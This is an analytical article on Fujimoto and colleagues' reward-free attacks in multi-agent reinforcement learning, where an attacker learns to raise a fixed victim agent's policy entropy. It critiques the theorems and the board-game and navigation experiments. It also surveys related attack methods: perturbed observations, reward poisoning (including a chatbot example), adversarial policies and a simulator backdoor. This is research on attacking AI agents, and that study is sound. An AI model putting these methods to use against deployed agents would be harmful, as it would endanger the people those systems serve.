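# Ted Fujimoto's work on reward-free attacks in multi-agent reinforcement learning

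## What a reward-free attack is

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. After each step it receives a number, called a reward, and it changes its behaviour to collect a larger total. In a reward-free attack, an agent with no access to the environment's rewards learns behaviour that harms another agent.

The name comes from *Reward-Free Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Fujimoto, Doster and colleagues asked how much an attacker could achieve if its only information was its victim's actions. Their attacker learns to create situations in which the victim's choices are least predictable. They call this unpredictability victim entropy. They tested the attacker in board games and a simple simulation, and the victim did worse in most of their tests.

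Ted Fujimoto is a research scientist at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. PNNL lists multiagent learning, adversarial machine learning, and AI safety and security among his research interests, and mentions an interest in AI policy. *Reward-Free Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* appeared at a workshop of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. His co-authors Timothy Doster, Adam Attarian, Jill Brandenberger and Nathan Hodas also worked at PNNL. The abstract on the conference's site states the motive most concretely, describing somebody who wants to disrupt autonomous vehicles or delivery drones but does not know their precise goals. None of the experiments involve cars or drones.

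### The basics, on a Breakthrough board

Breakthrough, one of the board games in the experiments, is simple enough to illustrate all the terms. Two players start with two rows of pieces each, at opposite ends of a board that is usually eight squares by eight. A piece moves one square forward, straight or diagonally, and captures only diagonally. The first player to get a piece to the opponent's home row wins. Pieces never move backwards, so every game ends, and there are no draws.

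A *state* is a position on the board, including whose turn it is. An *action* is a legal move. At the end of the game, the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1. Every earlier move earns 0. A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions, which assigns a probability to each legal move in each position. An agent with a greedy policy always plays the move that looks best.

When every reward before the last move is zero, an agent needs a way to judge positions in mid-game. It can use the *state value*, which is the total future reward it expects from a position on, with later rewards counting for less. A reward n steps ahead is multiplied by γⁿ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1.

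The agents in the board games learn by *deep Q-learning*. A neural network takes a position and gives each move a Q-value. This is an estimate of the discounted reward the agent will get if it plays that move and then plays as well as it can. Training moves the Q-value towards the reward just received plus γ times the best Q-value in the next position. Over many games, the effect of wins and losses spreads from the Q-values in final positions back to those in openings. While it learns, the agent makes some random moves to test options it would otherwise never try. After training, it plays the move with the highest Q-value.

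With two agents, the setting becomes a *Markov game*, in which the next state can depend on both agents' actions. Fujimoto and colleagues write theirs as M = (S, (A_α, A_ν), P, R_ν), where S is the set of states, A_α and A_ν are the actions available to the attacker α and the victim ν, P gives the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and R_ν is the victim's reward function. The attacker has no reward function R_α. The victim has already finished learning, and its policy stays fixed while the attacker trains. This makes the attacker's problem much easier, because the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment.

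The name "reward-free" is slightly misleading. The attacker still learns from a reward after each move, as any reinforcement learning agent must, but it computes that reward from its observations of the victim and receives none from the game.

### How the idea developed

Fujimoto reached this set-up in steps, and each step took something away from the attacker. Dowling, Fujimoto and Hodas (2020) presented the earliest version, *Policy Convergence Under the Influence of Antagonistic Agents in Markov Games*, as a plan at a NeurIPS workshop on pre-registration, where reviewers judge a study before anyone runs it. Their antagonist had its own set of actions, and its objective was the negative of the victim's. They mainly wanted to know when the policies of several agents, all learning at once, settle down, and they used the antagonist to motivate the question. They planned to use five agents,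 cover pairings such as antagonist with victim and victim with neutral, and vary whether the agents saw each other's actions exactly, through noise, or not at all. According to Dowling's web page for *Policy Convergence*, the results would appear in the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, but the volume for that workshop, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contains no such paper.

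In February 2021, Fujimoto, Doster and three PNNL colleagues presented a paper on a different kind of attacker at an AAAI workshop on games. *The Effect of Antagonistic Behavior in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers a hostile designer who has no access to the environment's reward function and trains the attacker to minimise the victim's state value over time. They concluded that finding weaknesses in a well-trained agent does not require direct access to the rewards. But a state value is a forecast of reward, so an attacker that can read the victim's value function has indirect access to the victim's reward.

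Fujimoto and colleagues seem to have come to share this view. In their December 2021 paper, they call the same design a "cheater" and keep it only for comparison, naming it the antagonistic value agent. After each move, its reward is the negative of the victim's value in the next state. The new attacker gets neither the victim's rewards nor its values.

The attacker still gets a lot of information. It sees the whole state, since the games are ones of perfect information, and it can tally which action the victim takes in each state. In the board-game runs of the full algorithm, this tally came to a million recorded actions. The attacker can also play the unchanging victim as often as it needs to, and it knows which moves are legal and when a game is over. In one set of experiments, Fujimoto and his coauthors also let the attacker read the victim's policy, meaning the actual probability of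 each move, as a stand-in for having watched the victim long enough. The claim that observation alone suffices therefore rests on the other set, where the attacker only counts moves.

In Breakthrough, the restriction is artificial because anyone who knows the rules knows what counts as winning. The board game stands in for cases like the delivery drone, where an outsider can watch the machine but would have to guess its objective.

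### Older attacks and what they require

The most direct way to attack a trained agent is to tamper with its input. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, added small perturbations to the screen images that agents received while playing Atari games. In many cases, a change too small to be represented in an ordinary 8-bit image cut the agent's performance by half or more. The strongest version of the attack requires access to the victim's network, including its weights. An attacker with access to only the training environment can train a substitute policy there and use it to compute the perturbations, but this attack is weaker.

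Reward poisoning happens earlier, while the victim is still learning. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) place the attacker between the environment and the learner, where it changes each reward r to r + δ to push the learner towards a policy the attacker has chosen. In one of their examples, a chatbot learns from users' reactions, and a hostile user answers a friendly greeting with anger, which the bot registers as a penalty. Their attacker knows the environment, the learning algorithm and the learner's current table of Q-values. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes attacks on the reward as a significant threat to safety-critical systems.

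The most similar attack is the adversarial policy. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained an opponent against a fixed victim in games between simulated humanoid robots, without tampering with the victim's inputs or rewards. The training used only the victim's sampled actions and a reward for winning. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never stood up, yet it won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. Gleave and colleagues defend the assumption of a fixed victim on the grounds that operators of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

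| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the attacker must know or see | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered observations (Huang and colleagues) | The victim's input | The victim's network, or the training environment | Trained |
| Reward poisoning (Zhang and colleagues) | The reward the victim receives | The environment, the learning algorithm and the Q-values | Still learning |
| Adversarial policy (Gleave and colleagues) | Its own actions in a shared environment | The victim's actions and the game's win-or-lose reward | Trained, fixed |
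| Reward-free attack (Fujimoto and colleagues) | Its own actions in a shared environment | The state and the victim's actions (in some tests, its policy) | Trained, fixed |

Fujimoto's set-up is more or less that of Gleave and colleagues without the win-or-lose reward. The notation is also nearly the same, including the symbols α and ν.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) later used "reward-free" for a different kind of attack, a backdoor. Whoever controls the agent's training simulator makes the agent perform badly whenever it ignores a hidden trigger, so it learns to obey the trigger. This attacker neither reads nor alters the rewards but controls the victim's training, whereas Fujimoto's attacker does not interfere with training at all.

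### The definition, and game length as a measure of harm

Fujimoto and colleagues informally define a reward-free attack as a sequence of actions, by an attacker that doesn't know the environment's rewards, that either lowers the victim's expected total reward or increases negative side effects. Elsewhere in the paper they use the term more narrowly, for actions that maximise the entropy of either agent's policy. The broader definition is more useful because it doesn't assume that raising entropy does harm. But it doesn't mention intent, so it would also cover an agent that got in the victim's way by accident.

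Because of the "or", an attacker can satisfy the definition while losing every game, provided that side effects increase. One of the attackers in the Breakthrough experiments depends on this. The paper measures side effects in board games by the average number of moves per game. The intuition is that an expert wants to win as fast as possible, so an opponent that makes the game last longer must have learned something about blocking.

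Their Theorem 1 connects the length of the game to the victim's state value. Take a victim that is going to win, and work backwards. The winning position has value 1. One step earlier there is no reward yet, only the prospect of that win one step away, so the value is 0 + γ × 1 = γ. Two steps earlier it is γ × γ = γ². Continuing in this way, a position n steps from the win has value

V*(s) = γⁿ, and therefore n = log_γ V*(s),

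where V*(s) is the victim's optimal value in state s and log_γ is the logarithm to base γ. Because γ is below 1, a lower value means a longer road to the win. The authors use γ = 0.9 when their batch-trained agents learn from game rewards. At that setting a value of about 0.35 means 10 moves to the win, and a value of about 0.12 means 20. Each halving of the value adds between six and seven moves.

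The identity had already appeared in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), which Fujimoto and colleagues cite. The paper expresses the value of a goal as the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps needed to reach it, a form that also covers environments with randomness.

Theorem 1 holds only if the game is finite, turn-based, deterministic and zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), with no rewards before the end. The victim must also win, play greedily and have the optimal value function, V*. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that an attacker who lowers the victim's value will lengthen the game, but no attacker can do this under those conditions. V* depends only on the position, so the number of moves to the win from any given position is fixed, whoever the opponent is. An attacker can lengthen the game only if the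 victim plays worse than optimally. Real victims do, and the ones in these experiments had trained against opponents that moved at random. Theorem 1 is a decent reason to expect low values and long games to go together, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the attack.

The authors rely on the move count for Breakthrough, Connect-4, and Havannah, a game in which players try to link up parts of a hexagonal board. They don't rely on it for Go, because an artificial Go player may keep placing stones until no moves remain, so a long game doesn't indicate a problem.

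A longer game may not be a side effect in the usual sense. Fujimoto and his coauthors take the idea from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), where a side effect is damage to something the objective leaves out. In the standard example, a robot knocks over a vase because its objective covers only the box it has to carry. Krakovna and colleagues explain that such damage matters because the environment does not reset, so a robot that has broken the vase can never again complete a task that needs it.

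A slow win at Breakthrough fits neither account. Nothing carries over once the players reset the board, and the victim's objective already accounts for the delay, because discounting makes a win 20 moves away worth about a third as much as a win 10 moves away. By the paper's own theorem, a longer game that the victim still wins gives it a lower discounted return, so it belongs under the other half of the paper's definition. It seems right that delay can hurt a machine's owner, and that a late drone may do harm its reward function omits. A car that behaves erratically among pedestrians is a better example. But the experiments include no harm of this kind, and even in the simulation with moving agents, collisions already reduce the reward.

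## Victim entropy and the case for raising it

Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over its options. Fujimoto and colleagues apply it to the victim's policy, one state at a time. If the victim has n actions available in state s and takes action i with probability pᵢ, its Shannon entropy is

H(s) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

They use this version in the simulation with moving agents. In the board games they use Rényi entropy of order 0.5:

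H₀.₅(s) = 2 log Σ √pᵢ.

Both are zero when the victim always takes the same action and reach their maximum, log n, when all n actions are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

A victim that chooses among four actions with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has a Shannon entropy of about 0.17 nats. The square roots of these probabilities sum to 0.985 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.285, and the Rényi entropy is twice the logarithm of that sum, or about 0.50 nats. If each action instead has a probability of 0.25, both entropies are about 1.39 nats. Rényi entropy is more sensitive to actions the victim rarely takes because the square root enlarges small probabilities.

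The attacker tries to maximise the discounted sum of victim entropy from the current state s₀ onwards:

V_α(s₀) = E[H(s₀) + γH(s₁) + γ²H(s₂) + …].

Fujimoto and colleagues try to raise the victim's entropy to make its behaviour more erratic. But the victim's policy is fixed, so the attacker can only influence which states the victim encounters.

The formula also has two side effects. Entropy is never negative, so each extra turn can add to the attacker's total, which stops growing when the game ends, even if the attacker wins. This gives the attacker a reason to prolong games whether or not that confuses the victim, though a small γ weakens this incentive. The attacker can also earn more when the victim has more legal moves, because the maximum entropy for n moves is log n. In Breakthrough, capturing the victim's pieces tends to reduce the number of legal moves it has.

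### The argument that uncertainty does harm

Fujimoto and colleagues start from the view that a policy that is uniform in every state is, in most cases, useless. Their argument then goes roughly like this:

1. In the states that decide a game, only a few of the available actions are good.
2. A competent victim concentrates its probability on those actions, so its entropy there is low.
3. An attacker that maximises victim entropy learns to steer the game away from such states.
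4. Away from them the victim is less sure of winning, so its state value is lower.

Their example is Connect-4, where players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. The closer a player is to winning, the fewer moves lie on the shortest path to the win. They also imagine an autonomous car surrounded by people, where nobody would want the car to give "stop" and "go" the same probability.

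They offer this as an intuition, and say they know of no theory that adequately explains how entropy affects the behaviour of several agents. They also do not claim that victim entropy is better to learn from than the game's rewards.

They also give rock-paper-scissors as an exception. The best policy against a capable opponent is to play each option a third of the time, which has the maximum entropy of 1.10 nats. A victim that always plays rock has zero entropy and loses every round to paper, so an attacker in this game should look for predictable victims.

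Connect-4 poses a problem for the third step. A victim has only one good move when it must block or lose, just as when it can win at once, so its entropy is low in both positions. Forcing the opponent to block is a normal way to win at Connect-4. A player makes one threat after another until a single move creates two, and the opponent can stop only one. An attacker that avoids low-entropy states will pass up many of those threats.

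### What entropy measures in the board games

The board-game victims play greedily once trained, so strictly speaking their policies have zero entropy in every position. In the tests where the attacker can read the victim's policy, Fujimoto and colleagues get round this by turning the victim's Q-values into probabilities with a softmax:

pᵢ = exp(Qᵢ) / Σ exp(Qⱼ).

Adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves these probabilities unchanged. The entropy therefore reflects how close the moves are in value, and so how indifferent the victim is between them, but not whether the moves are good or bad.

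The following values are invented to illustrate this. Each position offers the victim four moves.

| Position | Q-values | Softmax probabilities | Rényi entropy (order 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every move wins | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.25 each | 1.39 |
| Every move loses | −0.9, −0.9, −0.9, −0.9 | 0.25 each | 1.39 |
| One move wins, the others lose | 0.9, −0.9, −0.9, −0.9 | 0.67, then 0.11 each | 1.19 |

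The attacker receives the same reward when the victim cannot lose as when the victim cannot win. It receives less in the position where one mistake would make the victim lose the game.

The differences are also small, because accurate Q-values in these games lie between −1 and 1. Adding a fifth equally good move to the first position raises its entropy from 1.39 to 1.61, which is more than the gap between a position where all moves are equally good and one where the choice of move decides the game. An attacker trained on this signal may learn as much about the number of legal moves as about who is winning.

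The argument holds only if, in practice, the victim's entropy is high mostly where its value is low. Fujimoto and colleagues say that some environments produce this inverse correlation, and they suggest it as a possible explanation for one of their results. They could have measured it, since they had the victims' values and policies, but they don't report doing so.

### The same objective as a way to help

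In July 2021, less than five months before the reward-free attacks paper, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques posted *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, which later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They wanted to train an agent to help another agent, the leader, without knowing the leader's goals, so they trained the helper to give the leader more choice. One of their measures of choice, "immediate choice", is the entropy of the leader's policy in the current state, and the helper maximises the discounted sum of choice over time. With that measure, the helper's objective is almost identical to the attacker's. Fujimoto and colleagues do not cite this work.

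Franzmeyer and colleagues draw on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to find the same intermediate things useful. One of these is having more options, so a helper can give the leader more options without knowing how it will use them. They model the leader as Boltzmann-rational, meaning it favors better actions but gives every action some probability, in the same exponential form as the softmax above. In an appendix, they also compute a policy from a softmax of Q-values.

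The tests include a foraging task and a game of tag. Helpers trained to increase another agent's choice did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. In tag, a helper trained on immediate choice protected the leader from its pursuers. These results are decent evidence that raising another agent's entropy can benefit it, at least in environments where the main danger is running out of options.

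Policy entropy would be a poor guide in the failures they describe, which involve a closed door and a blocked hallway. Suppose the leader wants something at the far end of a hallway. While the way is clear, one move is much better than the others, so entropy is low. If the helper stands in the way, the remaining moves are about equally bad, and entropy rises. The problem with a closed door is that a leader inside the room may have as many next steps as one in an open room, so a helper guided by the leader's current entropy has little reason to open the door.

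Whether raising the other agent's entropy helps or harms it depends on why that entropy was low. A leader cornered in tag has low entropy because it has only one way out, so giving it others helps. In a clear hallway, the leader's entropy is low because it can get what it wants, and making it indifferent means taking that away. The designer's intentions make no difference, because a "helper" and an "attacker" that maximise the same sum, alongside the same agent in the same environment, have the same behaviour to learn.

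### The three phases of the algorithm

An attacker that cannot read the victim's policy has to estimate it. *Empirical victim entropy*, Ĥ(s), uses the same formulas as before but replaces the probability of each action i with the fraction of the victim's observed actions in state s that were i. The attacker can't compute this reward until it has seen the victim act in many states, so it has to explore first.

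*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) provides a framework for this situation. In an exploration phase, an agent collects experience without any reward. In a planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute a good policy from the recorded data alone, a problem called batch reinforcement learning. For each state and time step, the paper's algorithm defines a reward given only for reaching that state at that step. It learns policies for each of these rewards, then collects data with a random mixture of these policies. It can ignore states that no policy is likely to reach, since they hardly affect the total reward.

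In *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework*, Chuheng Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020) needed far fewer policies. Their explorer maximises the Rényi entropy of the state-action pairs it visits, so it tries every action in every state as evenly as the environment allows. They prefer Rényi entropy because it falls more sharply than Shannon entropy when any pair becomes very rare. In a small example with two states and two actions, the policy that maximised Shannon entropy needed 88 samples on average to see every pair. Maximising Rényi entropy of order 0.5 reduced this to 47, and the best possible average was 32.

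Fujimoto and colleagues build their algorithm on this work:

1. *Exploration.* The attacker plays against the victim and learns by deep Q-learning. Its reward in each state is the Rényi entropy of its own policy, which is a softmax of its own Q-values.
2. *Rollout.* The attacker plays the resulting policy against the victim and records the games. It also keeps a table of how often the victim takes each action in each state.
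3. *Planning.* The attacker learns a new policy from the recorded games by a batch version of deep Q-learning. The reward is the empirical victim entropy, or −1 for any state missing from the table, so that the attacker learns to avoid unfamiliar states.

Games got longer during exploration, and they took this as evidence that the attacker was exploring adequately. This evidence is weak because a reward that is positive on every turn and zero at the end would also make games longer.

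More seriously, they do not specify how the victim chose its moves during the rollout. A greedy victim makes the same move every time it reaches a given position, so the table would show zero entropy everywhere, and planning would teach the attacker only to stay in familiar positions. An appendix describes the agents as ε-greedy, meaning they make a random move with a small probability ε and otherwise play greedily. Except where moves tie for best, the entropy of such a victim depends only on ε and the number of legal moves. The table would show how close the victim's Q-values are only if the victim drew its moves from the softmax.

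### What the theorems guarantee

Suppose the attacker plays uniformly at random and can record the victim's actions, and let S_α be the set of states it can reach this way. Then, by Theorem 2, for any ε > 0 there is an algorithm that approximates the victim's entropy H(s) to within ε for every s in S_α.

The proof gives an algorithm that counts actions in a table and keeps an older and a newer entropy estimate for each state. It stops when the differences between the two estimates, summed over all states, total less than ε. The starting values prevent it from stopping while any state remains unvisited. But after one visit to a state, the attacker has seen only one action there, so the new estimate is zero, which is also the older estimate's starting value. As written, the algorithm can therefore stop after one visit to each state and return zero for all of them. The stopping rule doesn't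 check that the observed action frequencies are close to the true probabilities, but they approach them if the attacker keeps returning to every state, so the theorem is easy to repair.

Small counts also bias the estimate downwards. If the victim chooses between two actions with equal probability, its entropy is 0.69. An attacker that sees only two of these choices estimates zero half the time and 0.69 the other half, for an average of 0.35. In states the attacker rarely reaches, the victim will therefore tend to look more predictable than it is.

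Theorem 3, which comes from Zhang and colleagues, says how much data is enough for planning. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, L the number of steps in an episode and q the order of the Rényi entropy. (The original uses H and α for the last two.) For each step, take a policy that maximises the Rényi entropy of the state-action pairs at that step, and collect M episodes, each with one of these policies picked at random. If

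M ≥ c (L²SA/ε)^(2(β+1)) · (L/A) · log(SAL/(pε)), where β = q/(2(1−q))

and c is a constant, then there is a planning algorithm that works for any reward function r. With probability at least 1 − p, it finds a policy π̂ that satisfies

J(π*; r) − J(π̂; r) ≤ 3ε,

where J is the expected total reward and π* is the best policy for r. Corollary 1 simply takes r to be the empirical victim entropy:

J(π*; Ĥ) − J(π̂; Ĥ) ≤ 3ε.

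With enough data, the attacker can get close to the highest possible total of estimated entropy. Zhang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1. Here, entropy can exceed 1 with three or more actions, and unfamiliar states earn −1. Rescaling the rewards would fix this mismatch.

The mismatch in exploration is harder to repair. Theorem 3 requires policies that spread their visits over state-action pairs, but the attacker's reward in the exploration phase is the entropy of its action choice in each state. An agent can choose actions very randomly and still keep visiting the same few states. Jin and colleagues point out that a random walk can take exponentially long to reach a distant part of an environment. When Zhang and colleagues collected data with random policies in a maze of rooms, planning failed. Zhang and colleagues' own training rule includes a term for the entropy of action choice,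 but adds it to a reward for reaching rarely visited pairs, which the attacker's exploration phase lacks. The attacker learns to seek out states where its own options look equal, so its exploration isn't quite a random walk, but the theorem still doesn't cover it.

The bound on the number of episodes is also far larger than the million actions in the attacker's table. At order 0.5, β is 0.5 and the exponent is 3, so the bound grows with S³A², ignoring the logarithm. Doubling the number of states means about eight times as many episodes. For a game with a thousand states and ten actions, S³A² is already 10¹¹, before the factors for episode length and accuracy, and Breakthrough has vastly more than a thousand positions.

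The bound gives a sufficient amount of data, but an attacker may need much less. Jin and colleagues proved that the data needed to plan for every possible reward function must grow with the square of the number of states, S, which is a factor of S more than learning with a known reward requires. But this attacker cares about only one reward function. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a less demanding setting, with a limited set of reward functions at the planning stage, where an existing algorithm needs data that grow only linearly with S. That setting seems to fit the attack better, though even linear growth means a lot of data for a board game.

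Corollary 1 compares policies by the victim's estimated entropy, not by the victim's reward R_ν, so it wouldn't guarantee harm even with these repairs. It would also apply to a helper that maximised a leader's empirical entropy.

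## What the experiments found

### Victims, attackers and scoring

Fujimoto and colleagues ran their board games in OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games for reinforcement learning research. For each board game, they used deep Q-learning to train a victim over 500,000 games against opponents that moved at random. The trained victims won between 95% and 99% of games against such opponents. A random player seldom threatens to win, so a victim can reach that win rate without learning much about defence. The team also tried self-play, in which an agent trains against itself, but none of the resulting agents could win consistently. Gleave and colleagues had given their attackers a harder test, using victims trained by self-play to be robust to their opponents.

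Each type of attacker then trained against the finished victim for 100,000 games, in ten separate runs. Besides the attacker that maximises victim entropy, there were three others for comparison:

- The *ordinary reward learner* receives the game's own reward for winning or losing.
- The *antagonistic value agent* is the "cheater" that reads the victim's state value.
- The *move maximiser* receives the number of moves it has made so far. A greedy player takes the shortest route to a win, so lasting longer is a crude way of getting in its way.

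Two greedy players that start from the same position play the same game every time. To vary the games, the researchers had a random player open each test game against the victim, typically for 5 to 10 moves a side, and then replaced the random player with the attacker. They usually ran 100 games per test and repeated the test after every 500 games of training.

The attackers in Breakthrough started with a real handicap because the victim had just had five moves against a random player. On a standard board, a front-row piece needs only six moves to reach the far side, so the victim may already have been close to winning. All the attackers faced the same handicap, but we can't infer from a win rate near zero how an attacker would do from the normal starting position.

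### Attackers that could read the victim's policy

In the first set of tests, the entropy attacker could read the victim's move probabilities.

| Attacker | Breakthrough: wins | Breakthrough: moves per game | Havannah: wins | Havannah: moves per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward learner | About 0% | About 21 | About 40% | About 70 |
| Antagonistic value agent | 40 ± 15% | 90 ± 5 | About 40% | About 70 |
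| Move maximiser | Just under 20 ± 10% | Slightly over 90 | About 40% | About 70 |
| Victim entropy | About 0% | More than 21 (no figure given) | 50 ± 10% | 64 ± 2 |

The entropy attacker almost never won at Breakthrough, but its games grew longer in all ten runs, so it counts as an attack only if longer games count as a side effect. The authors describe its behaviour as the closest to pure antagonism, since it learned to obstruct but not to win. A simpler explanation is that it prolonged games to collect entropy for as many turns as it could.

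The move maximiser's results support the simpler reading. It used no information about the victim's policy, yet it made games very long and won far more often than the entropy attacker. Breakthrough has no draws, so a player that delays defeat long enough will sometimes win by accident.

The antagonistic value agent did best, but its reward has a similar flaw. Whenever the victim expects to lose, its value estimate is negative and the attacker's reward is positive, so the attacker can get more reward by prolonging a game it is winning than by finishing it. In *Minimax Exploiter*, Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024) guarded against this in an agent of this kind, which receives the ordinary game reward plus a term for lowering its opponent's value estimate. They shift that term so that it never exceeds zero.

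Their results also suggest that a victim's values are more useful to an attacker the more accurate they are. In tic-tac-toe, where the opponent evaluated every position perfectly, an agent that adopted the opposite of its opponent's evaluation learned quickly. In Connect 4, where the opponent looked only three moves ahead, the same agent's average score fell to about −0.75, where −1 means losing every game. An agent that combined the game reward with the opponent's evaluation, weighted at just 0.01, did much better and learned faster than an ordinary deep Q-learner. Inaccurate values may also explain why reading the victim's values did not help in Havannah, where Fujimoto and colleagues consider their victim weak.

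The entropy attacker won more often than the others in Havannah, but by no more than its own margin of error, and the paper's main text calls its win rate "similar" to the ordinary learner's. Its games were also shorter in all ten runs, so by the paper's measure of side effects, it did less harm than an agent that was trying to win. These results may not contradict each other, because an attacker that wins more can also finish sooner. The average game lengths also include games the victim lost, while the theorem linking game length to state value covers only games the victim won.

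All ten attackers of each type faced the same victim, so the margins reflect luck in training the attacker and do not measure how the results would change with another victim. The researchers also trained a victim for Connect-4 and list network settings for Go, but report no results for either game.

### Cooperative navigation

The third environment is a simulation in which three agents move around a plane and try to cover a set of landmarks without bumping into each other. Rewards are negative, and they fall as the agents get further from the landmarks and with each collision. Fujimoto and colleagues trained three groups for two million steps each using MADDPG, a method in which each agent has its own policy but learns from a value estimate that accounts for every agent's actions. One group was normal, and each of the other two contained an attacker that targeted one companion, either by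 lowering that companion's value or by raising its entropy.

The normal group ran for 500 steps before an attacker replaced one of its members. The researchers repeated this ten times for each attacker and compared the results with a normal group that had no attacker. With the antagonistic value agent, the group's reward dropped and settled at about −14 ± 5. The reward kept falling with the entropy attacker, and it differed more and more between runs.

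This experiment lacks some basic controls. Nobody replaced the missing member with an agent that moved at random, one that stood still, or a normal agent from a different group, and losing a trained partner may hurt a team whatever takes its place. This weakens what at first looks like the paper's best evidence for raising entropy, that the attacker that could read values did less damage. *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a web page on attacks between simulated humanoids, includes controls of this kind. In the game between a runner and a blocker, the trained blocker won 71% of the time, again without blocking anyone. The runner had no such trouble with a blocker that moved at random or one that exerted no force on its joints.

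The shape of the curve also suggests a less interesting explanation, that the attacker may have wandered off without affecting the other agents. Three agents can form only three pairs, so collisions can lower the group's reward by at most six points per step, even if each collision counts against both agents. A reward that keeps falling must therefore come from at least one agent moving further and further away from the landmarks. If each agent's own distance counts towards the group's total, the attacker could have caused the whole decline by itself. If only the nearest agent to each landmark counts, the other two must have left as well, which would be a much more interesting result. The paper's description of the reward fits either reading, and the paper doesn't report where the agents went.

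The attacker's reward makes wandering more plausible. The entropy in the paper's pseudocode measures how unsure the victim's policy would be if it were given the attacker's observation. An attacker might raise this entropy by moving somewhere unusual, whatever the victim is doing. The pseudocode also has all three agents learning at once, so the victim isn't static, unlike in the board games.

### Learning from observed moves alone

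The second set of board-game tests used the full three-phase algorithm. The attacker recorded 100,000 transitions, each made up of a state, an action, the next state and a reward, and counted a million of the victim's actions. For comparison, Fujimoto and colleagues trained some batch learners on the game's real rewards and others on random rewards of −1, 0 or 1.

In Breakthrough, the attacker trained on empirical victim entropy won close to 100% of its games. The agents trained on real rewards won about 40% (± 20), and those trained on random rewards won about 10%. In Havannah, all three did about the same, so training on the victim's entropy was no more useful than training on random rewards. The authors suspect that the Havannah victim had not really learned to win and was mostly guessing, which would make its moves less informative.

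In Breakthrough, an attacker that could only count the victim's moves won almost every game against what the authors consider their strongest victim, whereas an attacker that could read the victim's exact policy had won almost none. The authors call this counterintuitive and offer two tentative explanations.

The first guess is that entropy gives the attacker something to learn from on every turn, while real rewards come only at the end of a game. The attacker won fewer than 1% of the recorded games. If a game lasted between 21 and 90 moves and the attacker made half of them, 100,000 transitions amount to between about 2,000 and 10,000 games, with at most 100 wins. This is a reasonable explanation of why real rewards did worse in the same test. The second guess is that this victim's value was low wherever its entropy was high, so raising its entropy also lowered its value.

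Neither explanation accounts for the gap between the two entropy attackers. The attacker that could read the policy also received a reward on every turn, and it should have benefited at least as much from any link between entropy and value. The authors admit they don't know why the method worked so well.

They don't mention a second oddity. The ordinary reward learner won about 0% of the time after 100,000 practice games, but a batch learner with the same kind of reward won about 40% after training on a small recording. Even an agent trained on random rewards won 10%. If the scoring was the same in both sets of tests, something about the recorded data or the batch training helped every agent, whatever its reward. The exploration phase is an obvious candidate.

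### What the appendix suggests

The appendix lists several details that might explain the result, but the authors don't discuss them as explanations. Only new experiments could show which of them matter.

The discount factor γ was 0.5 for victim entropy but 0.9 for real and random rewards. At 0.5, a reward five moves away counts for 3% of its value, and at 0.9 it counts for 59%. The lower setting can make batch learning more stable, because Q-learning builds each estimate on other estimates and a constant error e can grow to e/(1 − γ), which is 2e at 0.5 and 10e at 0.9. A setting of 0.5 would make little sense for a reward that arrives only at the end of the game, so there was some reason to treat the agents differently. Still, the comparison changes both the reward and the discount factor.

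It is also unclear what the entropy reward measured. Breakthrough has so many positions that most of those after the opening will be rare. A position seen only once scores zero, and one missing from the table scores −1, so the attacker may have learned mainly to tell familiar positions from unfamiliar ones. If the victim played greedily during the recording, which the paper doesn't specify, even common positions scored zero.

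This reward does not favour winning, so the wins must have been a by-product of something else. When the attacker makes a winning move, the victim has no reply to count, and the move earns either zero or −1.

Fujimoto and his coauthors report that the attacker reached near-optimal play "immediately", and they tested it every 500 iterations. By the first test, it had drawn 128,000 samples, little more than one pass through the data, and had refreshed its target network, an older copy of the network used to compute its estimates, only five times. Each refresh carries information about later rewards roughly one move further back. If "immediately" means by the first test, planning only a few moves ahead was enough to beat this victim.

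That would fit a victim with a simple weakness in its defence, which training against random players might leave. The authors compare the result to image classifiers that are accurate on familiar pictures but fail on adversarial ones.

### Batch learning with the wrong rewards

Later research has made it less surprising that an agent can do well when trained on a reward that has little to do with its task. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents with five offline (batch) methods. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the negatives of the true rewards. On many datasets the agents still performed well, and a few did better than agents trained on the true rewards.

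Li and colleagues' explanation is that many batch methods are pessimistic, meaning they penalise actions the data don't cover, so the agent learns to stay where it has data. In many datasets, staying there happens to be good behaviour. They illustrate this with a small grid containing a key and some lava. Recordings that touch the lava stop early, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever, so the longest recordings are the successful ones. A pessimistic learner that just tries to keep going ends up at the key, even if every reward label is wrong. They prove that with enough data and pessimism, and a dataset biased in this way, the learned policy comes close to the best one.

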